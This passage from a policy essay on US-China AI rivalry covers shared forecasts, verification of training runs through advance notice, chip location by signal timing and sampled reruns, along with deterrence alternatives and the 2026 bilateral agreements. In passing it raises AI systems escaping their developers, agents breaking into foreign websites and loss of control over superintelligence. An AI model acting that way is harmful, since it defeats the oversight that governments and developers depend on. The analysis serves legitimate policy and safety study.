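Sharing a forecast does not solve the commitment problem and may confirm the declining state's worst fears, but it lets the two governments plan a slower shift in power. In the earlier example of a declining state with half the prize and a war cost of 1, a drop from 50 to 38 per cent in one period leads to war because fighting is worth 4 and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52.

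The two states can avoid war if they agree to spread the same drop over two periods, at 6 points each. In the second period, fighting is worth only 3.4 to the declining state, and the rising state can match that. Waiting in the first period is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.4 = 4.06, slightly more than fighting. The declining state ends up just as weak, but it never does better by attacking. To draw up such a schedule, both governments need to accept the same forecast, and the declining state must be able to check that its rival is keeping to the schedule.

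They might also disagree about how to measure the gap, as CAISI and DeepSeek did. Common tests would narrow such disagreements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would give both governments similar tests, though they could still keep their results secret.

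Each government also has a motive to distort what it shares. American officials might want to play down their lead when talking to Beijing while boasting about it at home, but Chinese officials can hear those boasts too. After his November trip to China, Trump told Fox News that "we're leading in AI by a lot".

### What if everyone can read it?

Publishing a forecast makes it easier to correct, since independent researchers can examine its assumptions and run their own tests. It also means fewer governments will be taken by surprise. But it can make bargaining harder. If voters know that experts expect a rival to take the lead in 18 months, a leader who spends a year on talks will have to explain why, and opponents may call any concession a surrender.

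The kind of political pressure a published forecast creates depends on what it warns about. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She wanted Congress to rein in the AI laboratories. A public warning that China was about to win would more likely have led to demands for action against China.

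A government can also publish a forecast without publishing everything behind it. People need to know the expected date and size of a lead to judge how serious the danger is, but they can judge it without knowing which building houses the main training run or when the run will start. Those details mostly help an attacker. It is probably best for governments to discuss their estimates of progress with each other, publish their methods and general findings, and keep information about targets secret.

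### What would make a shared forecast believable?

A government that fears its rival will not trust the rival's account of its own AI progress, so the forecast needs some form of verification to support it. The easiest form to arrange is advance notice of large training runs. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of long-range missile launches at least a day in advance. Governments could do the same for training runs above an agreed amount of computing.

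Giving notice of a run requires no new technology, but a government planning a secret run would not announce it. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States is conducting one. If they cannot detect secret runs, they learn nothing from the absence of a notice. If they have a 70 per cent chance of detecting such a run and have found nothing, they can lower their estimate to 7 per cent.

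Counting chips would help governments detect secret training runs. Satellites can already find large data centres, and governments could locate individual chips by timing their replies to a server. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server.

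American legislators plan to add tracking of licensed chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to UA.News' *《南华早报》：中国将与美国国会两党接触*, which summarises a South China Morning Post report. The United States could then track some of China's chips, while China still couldn't track any American ones. The tracking might not cover many chips, since Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, as The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A chip's location also wouldn't show who was using it, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries.

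Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, and companies fear that inspectors would steal their secrets. In one approach, the developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training and gives the inspector a short digital fingerprint of each copy. Nobody can reconstruct the model from a fingerprint, but a copy would no longer match its fingerprint if the developer later altered it. The inspector then picks some intervals at random. A computer that both sides have examined, kept inside the developer's building, reruns the training for those intervals and shows only whether the results match.

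If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, checking 60 of them would expose it about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences without giving the developer room to cheat. Both governments would also have to trust the computer.

| Method | Readiness in 2026 | What it could miss |
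|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Ready for large sites | Buried or small sites, and all software |
| Notice of training runs | Ready once governments agree and companies must report | Runs that nobody announces |
| Locating chips by signal timing | Feasible for chips with suitable keys and software | Chips outside the scheme, and who is using them |
| Rerunning samples of training | Understood in principle, with no equipment that both governments trust | Work on undeclared chips |

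None of these methods would reliably reveal a better algorithm. An intelligence recursion would also be hard to detect with them, because it could consist of thousands of small experiments that look like ordinary research.

The two governments should also agree in advance on what happens when inspectors find something suspicious. They might first demand an explanation within days, then carry out an inspection, and then require a pause in the training run until the question is settled. In the earlier example of breakout time, a government needed five months to respond, including two for detection. An automatic pause within two weeks of detection would cut that to two and a half months. The pause should be easy to reverse because some alarms will be false, and a developer can recover from losing two weeks much more easily than from losing its data centre.

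### Could inspectors help an attacker?

Inspectors sent to confirm that a project is harmless may also learn how to destroy it. In the earlier example, better knowledge of the target lowered the attack threshold from 40 to 25 per cent. Suppose inspectors gain that knowledge, including where the developer keeps its backups, and their findings also lower their government's estimate of the chance of a decisive lead from 35 to 30 per cent. The government would have waited before the inspections, but now it attacks because the threshold has fallen below its estimate.

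Withholding the addresses of large data centres would do little good, since satellites can find them. Developers have more reason to protect their training schedules, the location of backups and the names of key staff. A computer that reports only whether results match would protect many of these details. The two governments could also open their sites at the same time, so that neither becomes vulnerable first.

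A more basic conflict is over where to put the chips, because a few large sites are much easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones, but also easier to attack. Clark passes on RAND's advice to build dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development doesn't depend on a few critical ones. If each government followed this advice, attacks would be less useful but inspections would be harder.

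### Could states make an attack less rewarding?

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM that he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress and would work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also show restraint in using its new AI capabilities, so that others do not expect it to subjugate them. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, collect as much intelligence as possible on Chinese progress, and protect its infrastructure and society against AI-enabled attacks.

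Mazarr argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after any attack, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes routine. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. Covert sabotage makes such promises especially weak, because a state whose training run fails may never find out whether its rival broke its promise.

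His proposal also calls for America to learn as much as possible about China's AI programmes while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, the concealment would make both sides' forecasts worse. Backups and stronger defences would be better than concealment, since they make an attack less useful without making the project harder to assess.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also borrows from the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI whatever course the race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. In the model's terms, these countermeasures reduce the loss from a rival's lead. If the loss falls from 100 to 50, the threshold for attacking rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

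Much of this would work without Chinese consent and even if forecasts stayed poor, which is a considerable advantage over verification. But Chinese leaders might conclude that the United States was protecting a bid for dominance. Defences also take years to build, and a project that can survive sabotage would be harder for outsiders to stop if its developers lost control of the AI. Resilience would protect a country much less if its rival made a sudden leap that nobody could counter, though Mazarr considers such a leap unlikely.

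### What have China and the United States agreed?

In November 2024, after the failed talks in Switzerland, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the governments' first AI dialogue of the Trump presidency in September 2026. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that Beijing calls the technology AI and Washington calls it super intelligence.

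The channel could reduce the danger of mistaking an accident for sabotage. In the earlier example, a suspicious government investigated a failed training run and still put the chance of sabotage at 33 per cent. If its rival had promptly reported the escape of one of the rival's own AI systems, and such a report was three times as likely after an accident as after sabotage, the estimate would drop to 14 per cent. The estimate would not change if the report was equally likely in both cases.

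Neither government has published a threshold for reporting. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested reportable incidents might include AI agents breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. As of mid-November, public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

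Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Chinese news agency Xinhua said only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

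None of these agreements gives either government the right to count the other's chips, inspect its data centres or receive notice of a training run, so they provide almost no new evidence about who is ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, which probably strengthened the Chinese suspicion that had derailed the 2024 talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks relations between the two countries may not now allow much more than the September summit produced.

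The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News). Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
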